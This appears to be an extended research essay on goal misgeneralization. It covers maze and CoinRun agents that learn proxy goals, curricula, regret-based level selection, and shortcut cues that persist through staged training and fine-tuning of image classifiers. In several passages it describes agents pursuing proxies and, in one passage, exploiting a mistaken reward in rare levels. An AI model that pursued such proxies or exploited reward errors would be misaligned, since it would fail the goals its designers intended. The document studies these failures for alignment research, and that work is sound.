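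Moving the goal is not enough if there are too few mazes. In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 100 mazes with random walls, starts and goals. Their method started the agent near the end of a demonstrated route, then gradually further back. With demonstrations of the shortest routes, this agent came within five steps of the shortest route in all 100 mazes, while an agent that always began at the normal start learned nothing useful. But no method they tried worked in new mazes, which they attributed to training on too few. Since each maze had its own fixed goal, the agent could have recognised the maze by its walls and recalled where to go.

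The learning model of Vastola and colleagues suggests why an agent might ignore a goal object that never moves. In this model, the agent's average action is a constant plus a weighted sum of features that vary between episodes. With dense rewards and uncorrelated features, each weight w changes as

dw/dt = kσ²(w* − w)

where w* is the best value of the weight, σ² is the variance of its feature and k is a positive constant. If the feature never varies, σ² is 0 and the weight never changes. The constant can still adjust, so the agent can learn the right action for that one value of the feature. Applied to the maze, this would mean learning to go to a certain place without learning to use the position of the cheese. That is an inference from the equation, since the model has no mazes and only one action per episode.

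Starting training episodes near a fixed goal can make one shortcut less likely but leave another. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated point to reach the end of a G-shaped maze. When episodes started at random places across the maze, some policies learned to reach the goal from only one side. The few early successes had all come from that side, so training taught the policy to move in the same direction everywhere. Starting episodes around the goal made this less likely. But the goal never moved, so a policy could still succeed by learning its location.

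Florensa and colleagues also point out that the best policy for one distribution of starting states is also the best for any other distribution over the same states, so changing the starts need not change the right decisions. By Li and colleagues' test, all four simplifications are aligned as long as the mouse sees both the cheese and the walls, because the correct move for any given picture of the maze is the same in the easy task and the full task.

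Fixing the cheese in the corner no longer passes the test if the mouse sees only its immediate surroundings. The mouse should go straight to the corner if the cheese is always there, but search if the cheese is placed at random, so fixing the cheese changes the right decision. Whether a simplification is aligned therefore depends on what the agent can observe as well as on what the designer changes.

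### Obstacles the robot could not see

An early stage can fail this test and still help, as it did in COHER, a curriculum for robot arms. In *Curriculum learning for robot manipulation tasks with sparse reward through environment shifts*, Sayar, Iacca and Knoll used COHER to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and place it at a target, or to push it there. The first of four stages had no obstacles, and later ones added blocks at fixed places on the table. The arm moved to the next stage once it succeeded in 70 per cent of tests when placing the cube, or 90 per cent when pushing it.

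Sayar and colleagues compared COHER with three methods trained only on the hardest stage. One was hindsight experience replay (HER), which learns from a failed attempt by treating the cube's final position as the target. COHER needed 22,101 episodes on average to learn the placing task, while HER needed 50,502. For pushing, COHER averaged 21,287 episodes and HER 28,594. The other two methods, HGG and CHER, choose intermediate targets by straight-line distance. They mostly got stuck at obstacles, and HGG never succeeded at placing the cube.

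The cube and the target moved between episodes, so the arm could not succeed by always going to one place. But the obstacles stayed put within each stage, and the policy received no information about where they were, so it had probably learned detours around those particular positions. Sayar and colleagues also ran the placing policy on a real robot, where it avoided the obstacles for four different targets, but they had built the table as a copy of the last simulated stage. They report no test with moved obstacles, so they did not check for this shortcut.

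Because the blocks were invisible to the policy, the correct movement for the same observation could differ between stages. In the placing task, the third stage took 7,948 episodes on average and the second took 2,576. Sayar and colleagues attribute the difference to the new block, which stood on the route the robot had just learned. The early stages taught some wrong decisions, but the curriculum still saved time overall. Training continued on the full task until the robot succeeded. Misalignment may do more harm when misaligned tasks keep appearing throughout training.

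A curriculum can also vary its obstacles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) reports that drones that process sequences of visual input succeeded in all ten trials when trained in several stages, and had a success rate of 0 per cent when trained in a single stage. Placing obstacles at random should make memorised detours much less useful.

### What the designer has to know

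Li and colleagues assume that the designer already has the causal diagram. In Sokoban, this means knowing that something hidden links the colour of the box to the reward, and a designer who knew that might not fix the colour. The test is more useful in a task with many variables, where a person could overlook such a link. Other researchers are working on ways to learn causal diagrams from data, but a curriculum based on a wrong diagram would lose its guarantee.

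An aligned task can also leave the goal undetermined, as when the cheese is always in the corner. The guarantee covers only situations that arise in both the easy and the full task, so it doesn't cover what the mouse will do when the cheese is elsewhere.

For an agent to learn the best policy for the full task, Li and colleagues also require the stages to include, between them, every situation that policy would encounter. A curriculum with the cheese always in the corner fails this condition. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure when training has covered enough. In a large maze no curriculum could include every layout, so the agent has to generalise, and it may then follow the proxy even if alignment has kept every stage from teaching wrong decisions.

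### Testing between stages

A designer who can't foresee every proxy can still look for one before moving the agent to the next stage. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, using a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. They trained one agent in mazes where the floor type, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on, and another in mazes with all four combinations of floor and side.

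With the usual pairing of pill position and floor, both agents went left 99.6 per cent of the time when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters set the pill's position independently of the floor, the rate fell to 53.6 per cent for the first agent and stayed at 99.6 per cent for the second. Changing the floor showed that the first agent had been following it.

This partly answers the objection that a designer must know which features matter. The experimenters only had to move the pill, the intended goal, to discover that something was wrong. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the cue the agent actually uses can be much harder.

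A low score on altered levels could also be due to a capability failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also test whether the agent does well on non-distinguishing levels, and whether it earns a high score for the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. For the mouse, they check whether it can reach cheese in the corner, and whether it still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. They never use the proxy goal score in training.

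In a small grid, a designer can test every combination of start and goal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* does this for agents that always take the move they rate highest. Each cell then leads to exactly one next cell, so every path ends at the goal, at another cell or in a loop. In an open eight-by-eight grid, average success was 44 per cent, but the average doesn't show which goals failed or where the agents went instead. If a mouse had learned to go to the corner, most paths would end there wherever the designer put the cheese.

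Such tests are harder to do thoroughly in larger tasks. Brown and Young in effect tested between stages when they evaluated their one-stage agents, using 27,600 test episodes per agent. Those episodes could have taken up to 5.5 million steps, nearly twice as many as a training stage, though most presumably ended before their time limit. A smaller test may miss a proxy that the agent rarely follows. If an agent follows a proxy in 1 per cent of altered levels, a test on 100 of them has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

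If the test reveals a proxy, the designer can add altered levels to the next stage but should hold others out for later tests. Some automatic curricula run a similar search during training by choosing levels where the agent's regret is high.

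## How often training must separate the proxy from the goal

The view that harder stages correct early proxies relies on those stages including levels that separate the proxy from the goal, such as mazes where a mouse that heads for the corner misses the cheese. If one such level in a thousand is enough, almost any varied later stage will include them by chance, but if training needs one in ten, the designer has to add them on purpose.

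### Moving the coin and widening the cheese region

Langosco and colleagues tried two ways of adding distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, they trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some share of the levels and at the far right in the rest. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, agents ran past a moved coin much less often, and larger shares helped further.

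In the maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner and varied its size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

A rough calculation makes this less surprising. In a region five cells wide, the cheese is away from the corner in 24 of 25 positions, so nearly every level distinguishes the cheese from the corner. But a mouse that heads for the corner first and then picks up the cheese nearby loses only a few steps. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. A detour of 20 steps therefore reduces the reward by 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. A mouse that takes this detour in every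 level loses about as much on average as one that misses the cheese in 2 per cent of levels and otherwise makes no mistakes.

So the share of distinguishing levels means little unless we also know how much reward the proxy loses in each. That loss depends on the exact proxy. Mazes with the cheese near the corner strongly penalize "go to the corner and stay there", but barely penalize "go to the top right, then look for cheese".

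### A formal definition

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define these terms precisely. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ. Let U(π, θ) be the return the same policy would get if the proxy goal were the reward. The regret of the policy in that level is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises U there also maximises V. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximises U there has a regret of more than C. With C = 0, every level is one or the other. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because the proxy costs something in them but not much.

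The definition requires only one policy that does well on the proxy and badly on the true goal, so a distinguishing level doesn't necessarily penalise every agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner. One mouse walks to the corner and stays there. Another takes the same route to the corner and then goes on to the cheese. Both earn the full proxy reward, but only the second gets the cheese. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

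Moving the cheese does not always separate the proxy from the goal. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns 0, so none has any regret. This happened in about 7 per cent of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated with the cheese in a random place.

### Why a small share may not be enough

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, where ε is more than 0 because real training never optimises perfectly.

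Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC on average after training. The proof constructs such a policy. It follows the proxy in every level, so it has no regret in the non-distinguishing levels and a regret of at most 1 in the others. Its average regret in training is therefore at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

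If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may leave this behavior unchanged. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.9, the same mouse loses more than 0.9.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A network might learn to look for cheese even if no training level required it. A share just above ε isn't necessarily safe, either. A policy that loses at least C in every distinguishing level has an average regret of at least αC, so we can rule it out only if αC is larger than ε. This product accounts for both of the earlier sweeps. In CoinRun, α was small but missing the coin lost the whole reward, while in the maze with a small cheese region, α was large but C was small for a mouse that searched near the corner.

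*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals have the same best policies in every training situation (α = 0), even a perfect optimiser may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

### Choosing levels by regret

Averaging over a fixed mixture of levels makes rare failures look small. An alternative is to judge each policy by the mixture of levels in which its regret is highest. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy for which this worst case is least bad:

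min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

where Λ is any mixture of the available levels and G(π, Λ) is the average regret over that mixture. We can think of this as a game in which an adversary picks the levels after seeing the policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a policy within ε of the best possible value of this objective is also within ε of the best possible return in any mixture of the available levels. This holds whatever the share of distinguishing levels in the original training mixture. Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every mixture, including the one it meets after training. If a mouse ignores the cheese and loses 0.9 in even one kind of maze, the adversary can choose only mazes of that kind,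 so the mouse's worst-case regret is at least 0.9.

They also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return in every possible mixture must be within ε of the minimax value. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. A mouse that sees only its immediate surroundings will sometimes search in the wrong direction, so some regret is unavoidable. Once its regret elsewhere is below this unavoidable amount, reducing it further doesn't improve the objective. The mouse might then keep following a proxy that causes moderate regret in some mazes, because every policy has higher regret in other mazes.

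Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to find an agent's weaknesses by choosing the levels with the lowest return, but this led to impossible levels. In most of their runs, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes selected for training, compared with about 18 per cent of mazes generated with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner. An impossible maze has the lowest possible return but no regret, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it.

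### Three mazes and three ways to train

To test these ideas, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid, where each cell has a 25 per cent chance of containing a wall. The first is a version of the corner maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and in a random place in distinguishing ones.

In the second environment, the maze also contains a dish, and going to the dish is the proxy. The cheese is on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and usually away from it in distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no cheese. To make the network more likely to learn the proxy, the researchers gave it six copies of the grid that marks the dish and only one of the grid that marks the cheese.

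The third is a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in non-distinguishing levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. These labels are approximate, because the best route depends on where the keys and chests are.

The researchers trained all agents with PPO, for 200 million steps in the first two environments and 400 million in the third. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. A separate program, not the agent, selected the training levels, and the training methods differed only in how it did so.

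Domain randomization, the standard method, draws new levels from the fixed mixture throughout training. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the mixture and stores those where the agent's estimated regret is highest. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also edits stored levels to create similar ones, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. If the store contained one maze with the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could make many variants of it, but it couldn't turn a maze with the cheese in the corner into a distinguishing one.

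Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each level. The researchers could work this out exactly in these small grids. They found the shortest path in the two cheese mazes, and compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in Keys and Chests. Exact calculation is impractical in most realistic tasks, so they also tried estimating regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its latest average return there.

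### The shares that each method needed

The table shows roughly how large a share of distinguishing levels each approach needed for agents to pursue the intended goal in the tests.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10 per cent | 1 per cent for all versions, less for some |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1 per cent | Less than 1 per cent |
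| Keys and Chests | About 10 per cent | Far less with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with exact regret did best. It worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels in all three environments, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. As intended, the methods selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels appeared in the original mixture, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret.

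The domain randomization agents that failed were still competent at pursuing the proxy, so their low returns were due to goal misgeneralization.

These agents saw many counterexamples in training. The training program ran 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps per round, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. If each copy received a new level every round, an agent saw about 1.6 million levels. When 1 per cent of levels had the cheese in a random place, the agent would have seen about 16,000 such levels, and it still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, about 2,000 levels with moved coins made a large difference, although the agent probably saw each of them many times.

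It is unclear why the corner maze needed a larger share than CoinRun. One possible reason is that an agent that only runs right often hits a moved coin by accident, as Armstrong and colleagues found, so training has plenty of successes to reinforce. A mouse heading for the corner passes through few other cells. The comparison is also a little uneven, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2 per cent result as preventing goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues report a great improvement, with further gains from more randomization.

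The threshold also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in only one grid, as they did the cheese, all the methods were fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Each extra copy of the dish's grid made it easier for the network to learn about the dish, and domain randomization then needed more distinguishing levels. Regret-based selection was much less sensitive to the number of copies, probably because extra copies don't change how much reward the mouse loses.

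Longer training can partly make up for a small share of distinguishing levels. In the dish maze with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, domain randomization agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the earlier model of correction, in which a smaller share slows correction but doesn't prevent it. With still smaller shares, though, domain randomization achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

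A high average return can also hide failures in specific situations. For the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent from each group and tested it in 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in the cheese's position. With better methods and larger shares, the mouse generally found the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed to find it in others.

### How the search for regret can fail

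Replay can only store levels it has already drawn. In these experiments, it drew new levels in about two rounds for every round of training, or roughly 3 million levels in a run of 200 million steps. If 0.001 per cent of levels were distinguishing, replay would draw only about 30 of them in such a run, and with a share of zero it would have none to select.

ACCEL can multiply a rare level once it has found one, but its edits have to preserve what makes the level useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version in which the last edit to each level repositioned the cheese, with the same odds of a corner or random position as in the original mixture of levels. If 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese in a random place, an edited copy of a distinguishing level had a 99 per cent chance of having its cheese put back in the corner. This version performed worse than the one that left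 the cheese where it was.

Another version of the program could move the cheese anywhere, or switch levels between having few keys and having few chests, regardless of the original mixture. It filled the store with levels that distinguished the proxy from the goal, and it prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original mixture contained no such levels. The designer didn't have to identify the corner as a proxy, but someone had to supply an edit that moved the cheese. Recognizing that the cheese's position might vary is already much of what a designer must do to separate the proxy from the goal.

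The estimate of regret caused the failure in Keys and Chests. Suppose an agent always collects all ten keys before it opens a chest. Its highest return in that level and its latest return both come from this slow route, so the estimated regret is about zero, although a better route exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent is unlikely to do well by chance in a level with only three chests. This bias hurt ACCEL more than replay, apparently because ACCEL could move further from the original mixture in the wrong direction.

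The same problem could arise in the corner maze if the mouse always goes to the corner. If it has never reached the cheese in a maze, its highest and latest returns there are both zero, so the maze looks impossible. The estimate becomes useful only after the mouse has found the cheese there at least once. It may therefore miss the levels that could correct a firmly established proxy.

More recent methods may not avoid this. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. A mouse that never finds cheese outside the corner fails every distinguishing level, so those levels would score no better than impossible ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that selection by learnability had not been studied as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

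Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. They propose a new estimate, which outperformed existing ones in their experiments, especially when combined with a program that builds levels step by step. This could help with cases like Keys and Chests. But a challenging level doesn't necessarily distinguish the proxy from the goal, so better general performance wouldn't by itself show that the method removes proxies.

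### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the reward function is correct on levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal, even if those levels are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, since designers can easily make mistakes about unusual cases.

For example, a programmer who has only seen cheese in the corner might write a reward function that checks whether the mouse is in the corner. The function would pass every test in the usual mazes. When the cheese moves, a mouse that goes to the corner still gets the reward, so it has no measured regret and the adversary does not detect the mistake. A different mistake might give a large reward for some useless action in a rare kind of maze. The adversary would then favour those mazes until training taught the mouse to exploit the mistake. Searching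 for high regret gives rare levels more influence on training, including those in which the reward is wrong.

Even with a correct reward, regret is an incomplete measure of harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with the best possible policy doesn't distinguish a helpful agent from a harmful one. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 in each of two levels where the best policy earns 1. Without any agent, the outcome would have been worth 0 in the first level and 0.9 in the second. The agent has helped in the first and done damage in the second, but its regret is 0.5 in both. The paper proposes using the outcome without an agent as one of the reference points. An adversary that maximises regret during training may therefore search for missed opportunities as much as for damage.

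### What a later stage has to contain

A harder stage doesn't necessarily contain levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal. Extra walls make a maze harder, but while the cheese is in the corner, reaching the corner still earns the reward.

A curriculum that selects levels by regret can still fail to separate the proxy from the goal. In the grid rooms of *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is always in the same cell. The curriculum favours rooms with high estimated regret, and the paper counts a room as mastered once the agent has no regret there. An agent that had learned only to reach that cell could master every room.

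A later stage that moves the cheese contains distinguishing levels, but it should move the cheese far enough from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried distinguishing levels that kept the cheese within a certain distance of the corner. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly in full tests however large this region was. Regret-based methods selected these levels more often and in some cases prevented agents from learning the proxy, even though the cheese was never far from the corner in training.

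These experiments all trained new agents rather than agents that already pursued a proxy. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. used either a fixed mixture of levels or one from which a program selected levels from the start. Their thresholds are therefore shares that kept a proxy from becoming established, and removing an established proxy may take a larger share. In the earlier model of correction, a mouse that pursues the cheese in only 1 per cent of distinguishing levels takes about eight times as long to change as one that does so in 10 per cent. However, a mouse trained on an easy stage can already find its way through a maze, so it may learn to reach moved cheese more quickly once it starts to try.

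Brown and Young's agents did begin their second stage with an earlier goal, but each stage had a distractor either in every maze or in none. The experiments therefore can't show whether an old goal would survive if it competed with the new one in, say, 1 per cent of mazes. Their formula suggests that the last traces of a proxy are hard to remove. Training lowers the distractor's value in proportion to the chance that the agent goes to it, so the decline slows as the agent visits the distractor less often.

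It is also unclear whether a designer should count the share of distinguishing levels within a single stage or over all of training. If a curriculum has six equally long stages and distinguishing levels make up 10 per cent of the last stage only, they are less than 2 per cent of all training. Judging by the corner maze, 10 per cent would be about enough for domain randomization and 2 per cent would probably be too little. To find out which figure matters, one could train mice with the cheese in the corner until they reliably went there, continue training them with different shares of moved cheese, and compare them with new mice trained on the same mixtures.

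## Evidence from image classifiers trained in stages

Image classifiers make it easier to test whether the order of training matters, because the experimenter chooses every training image. The experimenter can present the same images all at once or in stages, and can make a cue reliable in one stage and useless in the next. A classifier only assigns labels, so its unwanted rules are shortcuts rather than proxy goals. But classifiers can help show whether a network learns something different when the same data come in stages, and whether a network that has stopped making its old mistakes has also lost the shortcut behind them. The maze experiments left both questions open.

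### One rule and three misleading cues

Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, imagine a biologist whose classifier recognizes huskies by the snow around them. The biologist collects new pictures in which snow no longer indicates a husky and continues training on those. But the colleague who supplied the new husky pictures watermarked them all, so the classifier can learn to rely on the watermark instead of the snow.

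To study such cases, Busch and colleagues built ConCon, a dataset of computer-generated images that each show four simple objects. In all three of its tasks, an image is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each task has 6,000 training images. In the first task, every positive image also contains a blue object and no negative image does. The same is true of metal objects in the second task and large objects in the third. A network can therefore solve any single task by learning the rule or by checking for a blue, metal or large object, depending on the task. The researchers test which it has learned on neutral images, which they generated from the true rule alone.

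The dataset has two versions, which differ in whether one task's cue appears in the other tasks. In the strict version, each task controls only its own cue, so blue objects appear in both positive and negative images in the second and third tasks. A network that has learned "blue means positive" will get many of those images wrong. In the disjoint version, the cue from one task never appears in the other two, so a blue object always indicates a positive image.

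This difference determines which rules fit all three tasks together. Let g stand for the true rule and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the presence of each cue. In the disjoint version, "positive if the image contains any of the cues" is correct for every training image. No amount of memory can rule it out, because the network never sees a counterexample. In the strict version, a rule r that fits all three tasks has to satisfy

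g ∧ (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". The rule must give a positive answer whenever g holds and at least one cue is present, and a negative answer whenever g fails and at least one cue is missing. No combination of cues can do this without g, so the true rule is also the simplest one that fits. Each strict task on its own is like a set of non-distinguishing levels, but the three together do separate the true rule from the cues.

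The table shows the percentage of neutral images that an ordinary convolutional network classified correctly, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a network trained on neutral images reached 97 per cent.

| Training | Strict version | Disjoint version |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, without old images | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| One task after another, with a store of 100 old images | 51.0 | 50.1 |
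| One task after another, keeping all old images | 72.6 | 49.9 |
| All three tasks at once | 95.7 | 50.0 |

In the disjoint version, every kind of training failed. The networks that kept old images classified nearly all images from the earlier tasks correctly, so forgetting was not the problem. They seem to have learned the "any of the cues" rule, since after the second and third tasks they called almost every neutral image positive. A network following that rule would do this because, if four objects get their colours, materials and sizes at random, fewer than 1 per cent of images contain no blue, metal or large object. Only half of the neutral images are positive, so a network that calls nearly all of them positive scores about 50 per cent.

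Research on continual learning, which trains networks on a sequence of tasks, mostly measures forgetting, and by that measure several of these networks would have counted as successes. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the field's standard tests still don't check for misleading cues.

### Why the same images taught less in stages

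In the strict version, the network that kept all its old images ended up with the same training set as the one trained on all the images at once, yet it scored 23 points lower on the neutral images. The variation between runs was far too small to explain this gap, with standard deviations of 5.8 points for staged training and 2.0 for joint training.

By the end of training, the staged network classified 99.7 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 86 to 91 per cent of new images from the same three tasks. The jointly trained network reached 98 to 99 per cent on the new images. Busch and colleagues conclude that the staged network had overfitted, but leave the reason open. It may have kept relying on the cues it learned first and memorised the images where those cues failed.

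The network trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, apparently in each stage. If so, the last stage of the staged training differed from the whole of the joint training only in its starting weights. This is a clear case of path dependence, but the misleading cues may not be responsible for all of it. Networks that start by training on a third of the images also have more time to memorise them. Adding neutral images in three stages would show how much accuracy a network loses from staging alone.

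A second type of model showed almost no effect of order. It uses a pretrained component to turn the image into a list of objects and their properties, then learns a rule about the list. It scored 69.9 per cent when the tasks came one after another with all old images kept, and 70.8 per cent when they came together. This model was weaker overall, reaching only 80 per cent even when trained on neutral images, so it had less accuracy to lose. Still, the effect of order evidently depends on the learner as well as the data, just as it depended on the pair of goals in Brown and Young's maze agents.

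### When a good first stage wears off

The order can also be reversed, with the cue useless at first and reliable later. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. They varied how often the texture matched the object in the first stage, then made the texture a highly reliable guide to the label in the second. They then tested the networks on images where the object belonged to one class and the texture to another.

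When the texture had matched the object only as often as chance in the first stage, the networks named the object in 30.5 per cent of conflicting images and the texture's class in 6.8 per cent. After one epoch of the second stage, they named the object in 4.7 per cent and the texture's class in 82.7 per cent. After 48 epochs, the effect of the first stage had disappeared, and all the networks named the texture's class every time.

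This is discouraging for a designer who hopes to teach the right rule first and then relax. However, these networks were still poor at recognizing the objects when the second stage began, so they had many errors left to correct, and relying on the texture was an easy way to correct them. A network that had already mastered the objects might have changed less. In Brown and Young's model, for instance, training stops once the current goal has enough value, and a cue introduced after that adds nothing.

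Park and colleagues also tried degrading the images in the first stage while texture still predicted the label perfectly. This made the task harder but did not penalize relying on texture, and the network named the object in none of the images where texture and object conflicted.

Another study of late cues gives a more hopeful result, although it also has problems. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) proposes the Einstellung Rigidity Index, named after the psychological term for a habit that blocks a better solution. The index compares a network that has already learned other classes with one that starts from scratch. It measures how fast each learns, how accurate it becomes and how much it relies on a suspected cue. In the experiment, the cue was a magenta patch on every image of two new classes. Covering the patch raised the accuracy of most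 of the previously trained networks from about 60 to 69 per cent, so the patch had interfered with their classification. Covering it lowered the accuracy of the networks that started from scratch by 2 percentage points.

The patch appeared only in the second phase, so the experiment can't show whether a shortcut learned in the first phase persists. The paper is also inconsistent on one of the three measures. In its table, most of the previously trained networks ended 2 to 3 points below the ones that started from scratch, but in one passage of the text they are 11 points ahead. The accuracies in the table support the 2 to 3 point deficit.

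### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Designers train many practical classifiers in two stages. They first train a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their task. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) asked whether a bias from the first dataset can survive when the second dataset doesn't contain it.

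They explain why it might with a simple linear classifier. Its input is a list of numbers x, its weights are w, and the correct label y is 0 or 1. For each training example, the gradient of the loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The expression in brackets is a single number, so every update is a multiple of some training example. If a small yellow square never appears in the new images, and its pattern has no overlap with theirs, then no update changes the classifier's response to yellow squares. Brown and Young's formula for maze agents has the same property, which is why in that model the corner keeps its value when it is absent from later training.

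Salman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures, trained a network, and fine-tuned it on other datasets with no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test image often made the fine-tuned network misclassify it. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer of the network than when they retrained all of it. With full retraining, several other network designs were more robust than the main one. The strength of the effect was unrelated to the number of dog pictures that had carried a square.

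They then added yellow squares at random to all classes in the second dataset, so that relying on the square would cause mistakes. Retraining the whole network on this dataset removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

A bias about faces was harder to remove. The first dataset contained 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so the network learned to associate men with old age. The second dataset had 2,500 faces in each group. Gender no longer predicted age, but the network still relied on it more than a network whose first dataset had been balanced, even when the researchers retrained every layer. This is stronger evidence of persistence than the original yellow-square result, because here the old rule did cause errors in the second stage.

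Ordinary datasets produce such biases even when nobody introduces them deliberately. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images containing a chain-like pattern as chain-link fences. After these networks were fine-tuned on a dataset of animals and vehicles with no fence class, overlaying the pattern on images still shifted their predictions towards particular classes. The pattern had no such effect on networks trained only on the second dataset.

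### The right answers by the wrong mechanism

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) examine what fine-tuning changes in a network. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to an image leave the predictions of both unharmed. A new background, for example, should harm the predictions of a network that recognizes objects by their background but not those of one that recognizes them by shape.

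In the main experiment, the researchers added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object, with the position of the box indicating the class. After training a network on these images, they fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows the resulting accuracy for a network that had seen boxes on 60 per cent of its original images. The last column shows how often the network's answer matched the box when the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box. A network that ignored the box would score about 10 per cent on this test.

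| Second stage | No box | Box in the correct place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a low learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

On images without boxes, the fine-tuned network appears to perform as well as any other. When an image has a box, though, the network's output depends mostly on the box rather than the photograph. The second stage taught the network how to classify images without a box but did not change its response to the box.

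To explain this, Lubana and colleagues consider the straight line between the network's weights before and after fine-tuning. If these are θ₀ and θ₁, the points on the line are

(1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, for t between 0 and 1

Each point is itself a network, so one can measure its loss, which is high when it makes many errors. The two ends are linearly connected if the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. The researchers conjecture that two good solutions must use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, even after allowing for units that could swap places. They show this for a small network in a simplified setting and support it with experiments on larger networks.

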